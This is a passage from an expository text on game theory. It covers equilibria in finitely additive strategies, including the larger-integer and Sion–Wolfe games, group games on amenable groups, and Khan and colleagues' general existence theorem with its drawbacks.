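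According to Khan and colleagues, Jens Fenstad identified this condition in 1967, and Massimo Marinacci (1997) and Christopher Harris, Maxwell Stinchcombe and William Zame (2005) later found it independently. The 1997 and 2005 papers proved that games satisfying it have equilibria in finitely additive strategies, even if the payoffs do not add up to 0. As before, keeping one strategy from each class leaves a finite game whose equilibria are ε-equilibria of the full game. As ε shrinks, these equilibria accumulate at a list of finitely additive strategies, one for each player. Expected payoffs are now continuous, so the limit is an exact equilibrium. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* proves that these games also have perfect equilibria, which are robust to small mistakes by the opponents.

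Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame also found that the games in this class are in effect the compact games with continuous payoffs. We can see this with Takahashi's intrinsic distance, now defined as the largest change in any player's payoff.

1. Two strategies in the same class are at most ε apart. Since this holds for every ε, each strategy set is precompact.
2. Treat strategies at distance 0 as one strategy, because they always give the same payoffs.
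3. Whenever the strategies in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, add a limit if there is none yet. This makes a precompact set compact.
4. If several players change their strategies, no payoff changes by more than the sum of the distances moved. Payoffs are therefore continuous and extend to the new limits.

Conversely, if a game has compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, we can divide each set into finitely many subsets so small that payoffs hardly vary within any rectangle they form. The 1952 theorems therefore cover every game in this class once we merge equivalent strategies and add limits.

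For example, the condition holds in the version of the larger-integer game where the winner receives 1 divided by the smaller integer. Adding infinity as the largest choice makes the strategy set compact, and it is then an equilibrium for both players to name infinity. Without infinity, two diffuse strategies form the corresponding equilibrium and give each player 0.

The original larger-integer game fails the condition. No matter how we divide the integers into finitely many classes for each player, some class of player 1 and some class of player 2 have infinitely many integers in common. If $m < n$ are two of these common integers, then $(m,n)$ and $(n,m)$ lie in the same rectangle, but their payoffs are −1 and 1.

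The integer-matching game fails too, because the pairs $(m,m)$ and $(m,n)$ lie in the same rectangle and pay 1 and 0. Yet the order of averaging never matters in this game. If the players name $k$ with probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, both orders give $p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + p_3q_3 + \cdots$, even when the strategies are partly diffuse. The matching game therefore belongs to the class of games in which the two orders always agree, but not to the class that Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame characterised, although Khan and colleagues treat the two classes as the same.

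Khan and colleagues think this line of work has returned to where it started, since finitely additive strategies were supposed to solve games that the older theorems could not. Milchtaich objects that the restriction excludes some simple and natural equilibria. For games in the class, though, the restriction avoids any arbitrary choice of payoff.

### Optimistic and pessimistic players

Flesch and colleagues allow a pair of strategies to have a range of possible payoffs and ask how players would evaluate it. An optimistic player evaluates each pair by the product extension that is best for them, and a pessimistic player by the one that is worst. In a countable zero-sum game, player 1 can guarantee the lower value if pessimistic and the upper value if optimistic. If one player is optimistic and the other pessimistic, they agree on every payoff, and the game has a value.

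If both players are optimistic in the larger-integer game, each can expect a payoff of 1 from any diffuse strategy. If both are pessimistic, neither can guarantee more than −1. Flesch and colleagues acknowledge that the game may no longer be zero-sum when the players evaluate it differently. They compare this to Robert Aumann's 1974 model, in which players may assign different subjective probabilities to the same event.

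An optimistic player always has a strategy that attains the best guarantee, but Flesch and colleagues left open whether a pessimistic player always does. In the matching game, a pessimistic player 2, who wants to avoid a match, can't use just any diffuse strategy. If both players use the same diffuse strategy, and it gives every set probability 0 or 1, some product extension makes them match with probability 1. Player 2 can avoid this by using a diffuse strategy that is equally likely to produce each remainder on division by 2, by 4, by 8 and so on. Matching integers have the same remainder, so the probability of a match is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and is therefore 0 under every product extension.

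These players evaluate every pair of strategies with the same attitude. In the optimistic equilibrium that Vasquez (2017) introduced in *Essays in Mathematical Economics*, players instead assume the best about their current strategies and the worst about any strategy they might switch to. Vasquez proved that every game has such an equilibrium. Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva developed the same idea in a 2021 paper as legitimate equilibrium. Khan and colleagues also attribute the idea to the 2017 paper by Flesch and colleagues, but that paper treats current play and deviations the same way.

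In the larger-integer game, two diffuse strategies form an optimistic equilibrium in which both players expect to win 1. Khan and colleagues object that two positive payoffs contradict the basic conflict of a zero-sum game. They make a similar objection about price competition, where two firms that both charge just below the monopoly price may each expect to undercut the other and earn the whole monopoly profit, although only one of them can.

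Vasquez's main example is price competition between two sellers with limited stock. Buyers go first to the cheaper seller, and some of those left over may buy from the other. Suppose demand at price $p$ is $1-p$, each seller has a stock of 1/2, and there are no costs. If both charge just below 0.4 and each expects to be the cheaper, each expects to sell 0.5 units and earn 0.2, although buyers want only 0.6 units in total at that price. Neither seller wants to switch, since a lower price would earn less, and the best higher price, 0.5, would earn only about 0.04 if the other seller stayed just below 0.4.

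In this example, Vasquez's theorem gives such an equilibrium at every price from about 0.19 to 0.5. Below 0.19, a seller would rather charge 0.5 and serve the buyers left over by the cheaper seller. Vasquez relates this to Edgeworth price cycles, in which sellers keep undercutting each other until one raises its price and the cycle starts again. Each seller's behaviour is reasonable at every stage if it expects to win the price war. This supports the equilibrium as an account of what the sellers believe, but they still cannot both earn the profits they expect.

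Vasquez calls optimistic equilibrium a weak concept and also proposes a stricter one, vague equilibrium, in which players would not switch even if they assumed the worst about their current strategies and the best about the alternatives. Every vague equilibrium is a limit of ε-equilibria with ε shrinking to 0. The larger-integer game has no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1, so it has no vague equilibrium.

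### Evaluating one action at a time

Milchtaich's best-response equilibrium doesn't require a payoff for two diffuse strategies played against each other, because it compares only the expected payoffs of single actions against the other players' strategies. It excludes actions whose expected payoffs fall short of the best by a fixed amount.

In the larger-integer game, a pair of strategies meets this condition exactly when at least one of them is diffuse. If player 2 is diffuse, player 1 gets −1 from every integer, so any strategy of player 1 is acceptable. Against any strategy of player 1, larger integers are at least as good for player 2 as smaller ones, so player 2's diffuse strategy is acceptable too. Now suppose neither player is diffuse. Then player 1 names some $m$ with positive probability, and player 2 names some $n$ with positive probability. Naming $m$ can be a best reply only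 if $n$ is smaller than $m$, because otherwise $n+1$ would do better. By the same argument, $m$ must be smaller than $n$, which contradicts $n$ being smaller than $m$.

If player 1 names 7 and player 2 is diffuse, the payoffs are fully determined, at −1 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If both are diffuse, each expects −1 from every action. Khan and colleagues count this against best-response equilibrium. They also object that the concept admits the equilibria just below the monopoly price. Milchtaich replies that the payoffs of single actions matter to the players because, unlike an outside observer, they know their own actions.

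On this view, a player need not be optimistic or pessimistic. Milchtaich proved that every best-response equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs is also a legitimate equilibrium, but some legitimate equilibria are not best-response equilibria. For example, suppose a single player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives 1 if it is rational and 0 otherwise. Choosing uniformly, with probabilities defined only for finite unions of intervals, is a legitimate equilibrium because every interval contains rational numbers, so the most favourable evaluation gives the player 1. Choosing uniformly is not a best-response equilibrium, because nearly all the numbers in each interval are irrational and give a payoff of 0.

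In the Sion–Wolfe game, Milchtaich describes an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise, while player 2 chooses just below 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. Both orders of averaging give payoffs of 1/3 and −1/3. But the game has another best-response equilibrium, in which player 1 receives 3/7. Player 1 chooses 0, just below 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and player 2 chooses 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A zero-sum game can therefore have best-response equilibria with different payoffs, even if each payoff is well defined.

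Yanovskaya's solution of this game is not a best-response equilibrium. In it, player 1 chooses a number just below 1/2 with probability about 0.17. But against player 2's strategy in that solution, any particular number between 0 and 1/2 gives player 1 a payoff of only about 0.17, while 0 and 1 each give about 0.41.

Unlike optimistic equilibria, best-response equilibria do not always exist. In one of Milchtaich's examples, three players choose numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 each lose the number they choose, so both must choose just above 0. Player 3 receives player 2's number divided by player 1's, capped at 1. This payoff is 0 if we average over player 2's number first and 1 if we average over player 1's first. Player 3's choice affects nobody's payoff, but the game has no best-response equilibrium because player 3's actions have no definite expected payoff. In a two-player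 game with bounded payoffs, every action has a definite expected payoff because it faces only one finitely additive strategy. Milchtaich left open whether every such game has a best-response equilibrium.

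## Why do games built on a group have equilibria?

Suppose payoffs depend only on the sum of the players' numbers. If one player can choose evenly from all possible numbers, every sum is equally likely whatever the others do, so the others cannot gain by changing their choices. In a 2013 article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, Capraro and Scarsini used this fact to prove an existence theorem. The theorem requires no notion of nearness between strategies, and it covers the larger-integer game.

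### Matching pennies as addition

We can write matching pennies as a sum by calling heads 0 and tails 1 and setting 1 + 1 = 0. The sum $x+y$ of the players' choices is then 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Player 1 receives $\varphi(x+y)$, where $\varphi(0) = 1$ and $\varphi(1) = -1$. If player 2 chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability, the sum is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever side player 1 shows.

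The numbers 0 and 1 form a group under this addition. A group is a set with an operation $*$ that combines any two members into a member of the set, subject to three rules:

- $(a*b)*c = a*(b*c)$ for all members.
- Some member $e$, the unit, satisfies $e*a = a*e = a$ for every $a$.
- Every member $a$ has an inverse $a^{-1}$ with $a*a^{-1} = a^{-1}*a = e$.

The group is abelian if $a*b$ always equals $b*a$. The integers form an abelian group under addition, with unit 0 and inverse $-a$. The positive integers are not a group under addition, because they have no inverses.

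In a group game, all players choose from the same group $G$, and player $i$ receives $\varphi_i(x_1 * x_2 * \cdots * x_N)$. The functions $\varphi_i$ are bounded and may differ from player to player.

If $G$ is finite and there are at least two players, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose uniformly. When player $j$ chooses uniformly and the other players' choices are fixed, the product is $a * x_j * b$ for some fixed $a$ and $b$. Each result $c$ comes from exactly one choice of $x_j$, namely $a^{-1}*c*b^{-1}$, so all results are equally likely. Every player $i$ therefore expects the average of $\varphi_i$ over the group. A player who deviates still faces at least one opponent who chooses uniformly, and so expects the same average.

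Rock-paper-scissors also fits this form after a change of labels. Let rock, paper and scissors be 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic modulo 3. Player 1 wins if $x - y$ is 1 and loses if it is 2. If we relabel player 2's choice as $z = -y$, player 1's payoff depends on $x + z$. Relabeling does not change the game, so uniform play is an equilibrium here too.

### Choosing evenly from an infinite group

On a finite group, the uniform distribution is the only one that stays the same when we shift the group. For infinite groups, this property can serve as the definition of an even choice. A finitely additive probability $\lambda$ on the integers is invariant if

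$$\lambda(A + k) = \lambda(A)$$

for every set $A$ and every integer $k$, where $A + k$ contains the members of $A$ with $k$ added to each.

No countably additive probability on the integers is invariant under translation, since all integers would have to be equally likely. But a generalised limit of the fractions $|A \cap \{1,\ldots,n\}|/n$ defines an invariant probability that is finitely additive. For example, adding 5 to every member of $A$ moves at most five members out of the range from 1 to $n$ and at most five into it. The fraction therefore changes by at most $5/n$, which tends to 0, so $A$ and $A+5$ have the same probability.

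Every invariant probability on the integers is diffuse. It gives the even numbers probability 1/2, because adding 1 turns them into the odd numbers, and it gives each remainder on division by $m$ probability $1/m$. But a diffuse probability need not be invariant, since one concentrated on the powers of 2 gives the even numbers probability 1.

Capraro showed that invariance allows the positive integers to have any probability from 0 to 1. For example, their probability is 1/4 if we count members between $-3n$ and $n$ instead of between 1 and $n$.

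A countable group is amenable if it has an invariant probability, one that gives $A$, $g*A$ and $A*g$ the same probability for every subset $A$ and element $g$ of the group. John von Neumann introduced the idea in 1929 in connection with the paradox in which a ball is divided into finitely many pieces that form two balls of the same size as the original. All finite groups and all abelian groups are amenable.

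### Averaging over every order

If several players use invariant probabilities, the order of averaging may affect the payoff, so the game still needs a payoff rule. Capraro and Scarsini extend the weighted average of Schervish and Seidenfeld to any number of players. With three players, there are six orders in which we can average over their numbers. Each order $\pi$ has a weight $\nu(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1:

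$$u_i^{\nu}(\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_N) = \sum_{\pi} \nu(\pi) \int \cdots \int u_i(x_1,\ldots,x_N)\, d\mu_{\pi(1)}(x_{\pi(1)}) \cdots d\mu_{\pi(N)}(x_{\pi(N)}).$$

The innermost integral is over player $\pi(1)$'s number, so we average over that number first. The weights are the same for all players and all strategies.

### The theorem and its proof

If $G$ is a countable abelian group, the game has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, and the same strategies form an equilibrium for every choice of $\nu$. Each player $i$ uses a probability $\lambda_i$ that maximizes the average of $\varphi_i$ among invariant probabilities. Such a $\lambda_i$ exists because the average of a fixed bounded function is continuous on the set of invariant probabilities, which is compact because limits preserve invariance.

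The equilibrium payoffs are simple. Suppose we average over player $j$'s number first. With the other numbers fixed, their only effect is to shift the group, and $\lambda_j$ is invariant under shifts. The result is $\int \varphi_i\, d\lambda_j$ whatever the other numbers are, and further averaging leaves this constant unchanged. If $w_j$ is the total weight of the orders that begin with player $j$, player $i$ expects

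$$\sum_j w_j \int \varphi_i \, d\lambda_j.$$

Now suppose player $i$ deviates to a strategy $\mu$. The orders that begin with another player still give the same constants, so only the orders that begin with player $i$ matter. In these, averaging over player $i$'s number $x$ gives a function of the sum $t$ of the other numbers:

$$h(t) = \int \varphi_i(x+t)\, d\mu(x).$$

The next average is over the number of some player $j$ who uses the invariant $\lambda_j$, so it gives the constant $L = \int h\, d\lambda_j$. To compare $L$ with what player $i$ had before, we define a new probability

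$$\lambda(A) = \int \mu(A - t)\, d\lambda_j(t).$$

This is the distribution of $x + t$ when we average over $x$ first, so $\int \varphi_i\, d\lambda = L$. It is also invariant, because adding $k$ to $A$ has the same effect as shifting $t$ by $k$, which makes no difference under $\lambda_j$. The deviation therefore gives player $i$ the same payoff as some invariant probability. Since $\lambda_i$ is the best invariant probability for player $i$, player $i$ gains nothing by deviating.

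The more general theorem of Capraro and Scarsini covers every countable amenable group in which each member $g$ has only finitely many conjugates $h*g*h^{-1}$. (In an abelian group, the only conjugate of $g$ is $g$ itself.) They average shifted copies of a deviation over ever larger finite sets that hardly change when shifted, then take a limit. The result is a probability invariant under multiplication on one side. The condition on conjugates makes it invariant on the other side too, by a 1979 theorem of Alan Paterson.

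### The larger-integer game

Let the players name any integers, including negative ones. Who wins depends only on $x - y$, so we again describe player 2's choice by $z = -y$. Player 1's payoff is then $\varphi_1(x+z)$, with

$$\varphi_1(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } s < 0, \end{cases}$$

and player 2's is $\varphi_2 = -\varphi_1$.

Player 1's best invariant probability gives the positive integers probability 1. Capraro and Scarsini state player 2's strategy in terms of $z$, where $-z$ is the integer player 2 names. Player 2's best invariant probability gives negative values of $z$ probability 1, so player 2 also names a positive integer. Both strategies are diffuse on the positive integers, so each player's integer exceeds any fixed integer with probability 1. These strategies are also an equilibrium of the original game, which allows only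 positive integers, because that restriction only removes possible deviations.

As before, player 1's payoff is $2w - 1$, where $w$ is the weight on averaging over player 1's integer first. The payoffs depend only on the weights, which do not affect the equilibrium strategies.

Khan and colleagues criticise Schervish and Seidenfeld's average and other rules because the randomisation that determines payoffs may change when a player deviates from equilibrium. That objection is weak here, because the weights stay the same after a deviation.

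The weights also determine the payoffs in a game where three players each name a pair of integers. We treat the pairs as arrows in the plane, add them, and give each player one of three sectors that divide the plane. A player receives 1 if the total points into their sector and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player names an arrow in their own sector, and for any given length, the arrow is longer than that with probability 1. Player $i$ then wins with probability $w_i$, the weight of the orders that begin with player $i$.

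### Games where the order does not matter

The larger-integer game doesn't require invariance, because any two diffuse strategies on the positive integers form an equilibrium. Invariance matters in parity matching, an example from Capraro and Scarsini in which both players name any integer and player 1 wins 1 if the sum is even and loses 1 if it is odd. A diffuse strategy that uses only even numbers would be easy to exploit, but any two invariant probabilities form an equilibrium, and the payoff is 0 for every $\nu$. The players don't need diffuse strategies in this game, since naming 1 or 2 with equal probability works just as well.

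In a two-player zero-sum game on the integers, we can test whether the order matters by averaging the payoff over long runs of consecutive integers. Suppose player 1 receives $\varphi(x+z)$ and chooses uniformly at random from the integers 1 to $n$. Player 1's expected payoff is then the average of $\varphi$ over $n$ consecutive integers, and player 2's number determines which ones. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at least the lowest average of $\varphi$ over all runs of length $n$.

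No countably additive strategy guarantees more than the limit of these lowest averages as $n$ grows. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, player 2 can choose uniformly at random from a very long run with a low average. Player 1's number shifts this run only slightly, so its average hardly changes. The lower value is therefore the limit of the lowest averages, and by the same argument the upper value is the limit of the highest. These limits are also the lowest and highest averages of $\varphi$ under invariant probabilities. So the game has a value in countably additive strategies exactly when all invariant probabilities give $\varphi$ the same average.

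| Game on all integers | Lowest average over long runs | Highest average over long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 wins 1 by naming the same integer | 0 | 0 |
| Larger-integer game | −1 | 1 |

The larger-integer game has no value because a run of integers far to the left contains only losses for player 1 and a run far to the right contains only wins. A circle has no far left or far right. Capraro and Scarsini extend rock-paper-scissors to the rational points of a circle, which form a group if we add positions and drop whole turns. In one version, a player wins by being less than a quarter turn ahead of the other, and all other cases are draws. Every invariant probability gives an arc a probability proportional to its length, so both players win equally often and the value is 0.

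This version also has an exact equilibrium in which each player chooses with equal probability among the same four points, spaced a quarter turn apart. Any other point is less than a quarter turn ahead of one of them and less than a quarter turn behind another, so it wins as often as it loses. Each of the four points draws against all four.

Each player's payoff may also depend on only some of the players' choices, as long as these include their own and at least one other. For example, suppose an even number of players each choose a point on a circle. Each even-numbered player wants to be close to the next player, and each odd-numbered player wants to be far from the next. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses an invariant probability, and the expected distance between neighbours is a quarter turn.

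### Loadings

Capraro and Morrison (2011), in *Optimal strategies for a game on amenable semigroups*, had earlier restricted the strategies instead of weighting the orders. They studied two-player zero-sum games and fixed one invariant probability $\ell$, the loading, as part of the rules. They compare this to playing with fair dice, except that an infinite group may have many kinds of fairness. The players may use only strategies from a set that contains $\ell$ and in which every pair of strategies gives the same payoff in both orders. The set must also be as large as possible, so it includes all countably additive strategies.

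The value of such a game is $\int \varphi\, d\ell$, and $\ell$ is optimal for both players because every allowed strategy gives exactly this payoff against it. The theorem does not require inverses, so it also covers the positive integers under multiplication. An invariant probability on these integers gives the multiples of 10 probability 1, because multiplying every integer by 10 must leave the probability unchanged. A player who wins whenever the product is a multiple of 10 is therefore certain to win, which is consistent with the fact that they can guarantee a win by naming 10.

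The value may depend on the loading. In one of Capraro and Morrison's examples, player 1 wins if the sum lies in one of the ranges 2 to 3, 16 to 255, 65,536 to 4,294,967,295, and so on. These ranges contain about 95% of the integers from 2 to 255 but less than 0.4% of those from 2 to 65,535. Invariant probabilities can give the winning set any probability from 0 to 1. The game also contains a copy of Wald's game. If player 1 uses only 100, 1,000,000 and similar numbers inside the winning ranges, and player 2 uses only 10,000, $10^{12}$ and similar numbers between those ranges, the player with the larger number always wins.

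Capraro and Morrison left open whether a game that has the same value under every loading can still have no value in countably additive strategies and different values under the two orders. The argument about long runs shows that no such game exists on the integers.

Capraro argued that the larger-integer game is fair, with value 0, using a loading that gives $A$ and $-A$ the same probability. But both strategies in that solution are diffuse on the positive integers, so player 1 wins under one order of integration and loses under the other, which breaks the rule about orders.

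A symmetric loading gives value 0 if the players may name any integer. Each player names a positive or a negative integer, each with probability 1/2. A player could do better in one order by always naming a very large positive integer, which earns 1 against the loading in that order and 0 in the other. The rules forbid this strategy because the two payoffs differ. The game is fair only because the players may not use the strategies given by Capraro and Scarsini's theorem.

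### Games the theorem leaves out

Few countable games have payoffs that depend only on a group operation, even after relabelling. For a two-player game on the integers to have this property, each row of the payoff table must be a shifted copy of every other row. The version of the larger-integer game where the winner receives 1 divided by the smaller integer does not meet this condition, because playing 7 against 4 wins 0.25 but playing 8 against 5 wins 0.2, though both pairs differ by 3.

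The players must also be able to choose every member of the group, or at least every member that the equilibrium uses. Payoffs in Silverman's game depend only on the ratio of the two numbers, so it is a group game if the players choose from all positive fractions under multiplication. The theorem then gives an equilibrium in which both players name fractions arbitrarily close to 0, and the player whose number we average over first wins the penalty. Players who must choose positive integers can't use these strategies because they can't go below 1.

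Some groups have no invariant probability. The standard example is the free group on two generators, whose members are words in the letters $a$, $a^{-1}$, $b$ and $b^{-1}$. To combine two words, we write one after the other and cancel any adjacent pair of inverse letters.

1. Take all words that begin with $a^{-1}$ and put an $a$ in front of each. The first two letters cancel, which leaves exactly the words that do not begin with $a$.
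2. By invariance, the words beginning with $a^{-1}$ are as likely as the words not beginning with $a$. The words beginning with $a$ or $a^{-1}$ therefore have total probability 1.
3. By the same argument, the words beginning with $b$ or $b^{-1}$ also have total probability 1.

No word belongs to both sets, so the total probability would be at least 2, which is impossible. So there is no even way to choose a word, and the theorem does not apply to games on this group.

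Amenability alone is not enough for the theorem either. The shifts $n \mapsto n+k$ and the reflections $n \mapsto k-n$ of the integers form an amenable group. But the reflection $n \mapsto -n$ is conjugate to $n \mapsto 2k-n$ for every $k$, so it has infinitely many conjugates and the group does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

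## Does every bounded game have a finitely additive equilibrium, and at what price?

Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies if the equilibrium may specify its own joint probability and only has to withstand deviations to pure strategies. Khan and colleagues proved this in July 2026 for any number of players and any sets of strategies. The drawbacks are that a zero-sum game may have many equilibrium payoffs, and that players may, with probability one, use strategies that are worse than others whatever the opponent does.

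### A joint probability as part of the equilibrium

Yanovskaya's fixed payoff and Schervish and Seidenfeld's weighted average are rules for calculating payoffs, and they are in place before anyone looks for an equilibrium. Khan and colleagues instead make the joint probability part of the equilibrium. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is a product extension $\mu$, a finitely additive probability on pairs of strategies that agrees with independent play on every rectangle. For every pure strategy $b$ of player 1, it must satisfy

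$$\int u_1(x,y)\, d\mu(x,y) \;\ge\; \int u_1(b,y)\, d\mu(x,y),$$

and the corresponding condition must hold for player 2.

The right-hand side is what player 1 would get by switching to $b$. Since $b$ is fixed, this depends only on player 2's strategy, so it is unambiguous. The left-hand side may depend on which product extension we choose.

For two players with countably many strategies each, the proof has four steps:

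1. Let each player use only their first $k$ strategies. By Nash's theorem, this finite game has an equilibrium. Independent play of the equilibrium strategies gives a probability $\mu_k$ on pairs.
2. The finitely additive probabilities on pairs form a compact set, so the $\mu_k$ accumulate at some $\mu$.
3. Under each $\mu_k$, the probability of a rectangle $A \times B$ is the probability of $A$ times the probability of $B$. This equation involves only three numbers, so it also holds in the limit, and $\mu$ is a product extension.
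4. Any pure strategy $b$ is available in the finite games once $k$ is large enough. From then on, switching to $b$ does not pay under $\mu_k$. Both sides of the inequality are averages of bounded functions, and the limit preserves all such averages, so switching to $b$ does not pay under $\mu$ either.

Discontinuous payoffs cause no problem in the last step, because the limit preserves the averages of all bounded functions, not just continuous ones. The proof also takes the limit of the joint probabilities, because separate limits of each player's strategy would not determine who named the larger integer.

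For uncountable strategy sets, the same proof uses all finite subgames, ordered by inclusion, in place of the sequence. With infinitely many players, each finite game includes only some of them, so we also have to fix what the others do. Any choice works, but it can affect the equilibrium. In an earlier draft of *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies* (2025), Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe interpreted this choice as a kind of belief about unnamed others, which one might call "animal spirits".

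Peleg's game shows how strange the result can be. Each of countably many players chooses 0 or 1. A player who chooses 0 gets 0, and a player who chooses 1 gets 1 if only finitely many players choose 1 and −1 otherwise. Suppose the first $k$ players choose freely and everyone else is fixed at 0. Then only finitely many players can choose 1, so all $k$ free players do. In the limit as $k$ grows, each player chooses 1 with probability 1, yet with probability 1 only finitely many players choose 1. Countable additivity would rule this out, because all the players would then choose 1 together with probability 1. If we instead fix everyone else at 1, each player chooses 0 with probability 1 in the limit, yet infinitely many players choose 1 with probability 1.

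### Games with approximate equilibria

The theorem gives less surprising results when a game already has approximate equilibria. Khan and colleagues describe two shops on a street that runs from 0 to 1, with customers spread evenly along it. Shop 1 must locate between 0 and 0.8, and shop 2 between 0.8 and 1. Customers go to the nearer shop, and the shops share them equally if both are at 0.8. Shop 2 should choose 0.8, and shop 1 should get as close to 0.8 as possible without reaching it. The game has no countably additive equilibrium, but it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0.

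In the finitely additive equilibrium, shop 1 is in the interval $(0.8-ε,\, 0.8)$ with probability 1 for every $ε > 0$. It gets 80% of the customers, and shop 2 gets 20%. The only countably additive limit puts both shops at 0.8, where each gets half the customers and shop 1 would gain by moving.

More generally, countably additive ε-equilibria accumulate at a finitely additive equilibrium as ε shrinks to 0. If strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, every finitely additive equilibrium corresponds to a countably additive one with the same payoffs, which recovers Glicksberg's theorem. Khan and colleagues also proved that if payoffs converge uniformly, any limit of equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game.

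Finitely additive strategies can also add a better equilibrium to a game that already has one. In another of their examples, both players receive the same payoff. Player 1 chooses a number $x$ from 0 to 1 and one of two projects, and player 2 chooses a number $y$ from 0 to 1. The first project gives each player $(2-x)(2-y)$. The second gives each player $1.5(1+x)(1+y)$, or 0 if either number is 1. In the only countably additive equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first project and both players choose 0, for a payoff of 4. There is also a finitely additive equilibrium with a payoff of 6, in which player 1 chooses the second project and both players choose numbers just below 1.

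### Deviations to mixed strategies

A finitely additive strategy can earn more than every pure strategy does against the same opponent, which is impossible for a countably additive one. Suppose both players of the larger-integer game use diffuse strategies and the product extension makes player 1 win with probability 1. Player 1 then earns 1, although naming any particular integer against player 2's strategy would earn −1.

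In an equilibrium of this kind, no player can gain from a countably additive deviation, because the payoff from such a deviation is an average of the payoffs from pure strategies. The payoff from a diffuse deviation, however, depends on a new product extension. If the deviating player could choose that extension, either player could get 1 in the larger-integer game by deviating to a diffuse strategy, so there would again be no equilibrium.

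Khan and colleagues defend the restriction to pure deviations by arguing that a finitely additive deviation isn't defined until we specify the limiting process that leads to it. They therefore favour finitely approximable equilibria, which are limits of equilibria of finite games that eventually include every strategy. No mixed deviation raises a player's payoff in any of those finite games, so a limit of mixed deviations within the same games doesn't raise it either.

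This is a good defence of the finitely approximable equilibria, but it doesn't cover the others. Suppose player 1 chooses among the integers from 1 to $2N$ with equal probability, and player 2 does the same from 1 to $N$. As $N$ grows, these strategies accumulate at an equilibrium of the larger-integer game that gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2. But they are not equilibria of the finite games, where player 1 would do better by always naming $2N$.

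### Which payoffs can a zero-sum game have?

In the larger-integer game, every product extension of two diffuse strategies is an equilibrium, because every pure deviation earns −1. Khan and colleagues conclude that every number from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff. Finitely approximable equilibria give only the payoffs −1, 0 and 1, depending on who can name the larger integer, as in the cut-off games.

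For countable zero-sum games in general, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the numbers from the lower value $L$ to the upper value $U$. The proof has two parts.

In any equilibrium, player 1 gets at least $L$. For any δ above 0, player 1 has a countably additive strategy that guarantees at least $L - δ$. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, some pure strategy does at least as well as this mixture. No pure deviation improves player 1's equilibrium payoff, so that payoff is at least $L - δ$. The same argument for player 2 shows that player 1 gets at most $U$.

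Conversely, player 2 has a finitely additive strategy that holds every pure strategy of player 1 to at most $L$, and player 1 has one that earns at least $U$ against every pure strategy of player 2. If they play these strategies, averaging over player 2's choice first gives player 1 at most $L$, and averaging over player 1's choice first gives at least $U$. A mixture of two product extensions is also a product extension, so every payoff to player 1 from $L$ to $U$ comes from some product extension. At each of these payoffs, neither player gains by switching to a pure strategy, so all of them are equilibrium payoffs.

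If a game has a value, every finitely additive equilibrium has that value as its payoff. In the integer-matching game, for example, all equilibria have payoff 0. Equilibria can have different payoffs only when the game has no value, and these payoffs then cover the whole interval between the lower and upper values.

The Sion–Wolfe game, in which each player wants to be just below 1/2 but closer to it than the other, is uncountable but has the same property. Let player 1 choose 0, just below 1/2, and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and let player 2 choose just below 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The payoff is ambiguous only when both are just below 1/2, which has probability 1/21. If player 1 receives $t$ in that case, the overall payoff is

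$$\frac{8+t}{21},$$

which runs from 1/3 at $t=-1$ to 3/7 at $t=1$. No pure deviation pays for any $t$ in this range, so every payoff from 1/3 to 3/7 occurs in an equilibrium.

Khan and colleagues give two solutions of this game as limits of finite games. If both players choose from the same finite set, whose largest number below 1/2 is $h$, repeated deletion of inferior strategies leaves player 1 with 0, $h$ and 1, and player 2 with $h$, 1/2 and 1. Each player uses these three numbers with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, in that order, and player 1 receives 0.4.

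If player 2 can get closer to 1/2 from below, player 1 receives only 1/3. Player 1's number just below 1/2 now loses to player 2's instead of tying with it. It also loses to 1/2 and wins only against 1, which 0 beats as well, so player 1 no longer has a reason to use it. Player 1 chooses 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and player 2 chooses a number just below 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities. If player 1 can get closer to 1/2 instead, the payoff is the upper value, 3/7.

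### Is a game with several payoffs solved?

Khan and colleagues think so, and consider it a mistaken preconception that a zero-sum game must have a single value. In their view, an infinite game stands for a large finite one, and the description of the infinite game may leave out something that matters. In the Sion–Wolfe game, it leaves out which player can get closer to 1/2. Each equilibrium then gives the right payoff for one way of completing the description. They admit that theory offers little guidance on whether the players' finite sets should be equal, and cite a game by Stinchcombe in which preserving the strategic structure would require the sets to be both equal and unequal.

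There are also reasons to answer no. Khan and colleagues cite Matthew Jackson's 2009 argument that equilibria of large finite games are misleading if the infinite game has none. In their 2025 draft, they also report that Jackson and Swinkels called results that depend on the fine structure of the approximation "pathological". Khan and colleagues respond by counting all the limits as equilibria, so the set of equilibria doesn't depend on any particular approximation, but the payoff remains undetermined.

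A solution of a finite zero-sum game also gives each player a strategy that secures the value, whichever equilibrium the opponent has in mind. In the larger-integer game, the same two diffuse strategies are compatible with every payoff from −1 to 1, depending on the joint probability, which neither player chooses. The game is therefore still unsolved by von Neumann's standard, which is based on what each player can secure. The theorem identifies the outcomes consistent with neither player having a profitable pure deviation, and for this game it excludes no payoff.

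### Dominated strategies

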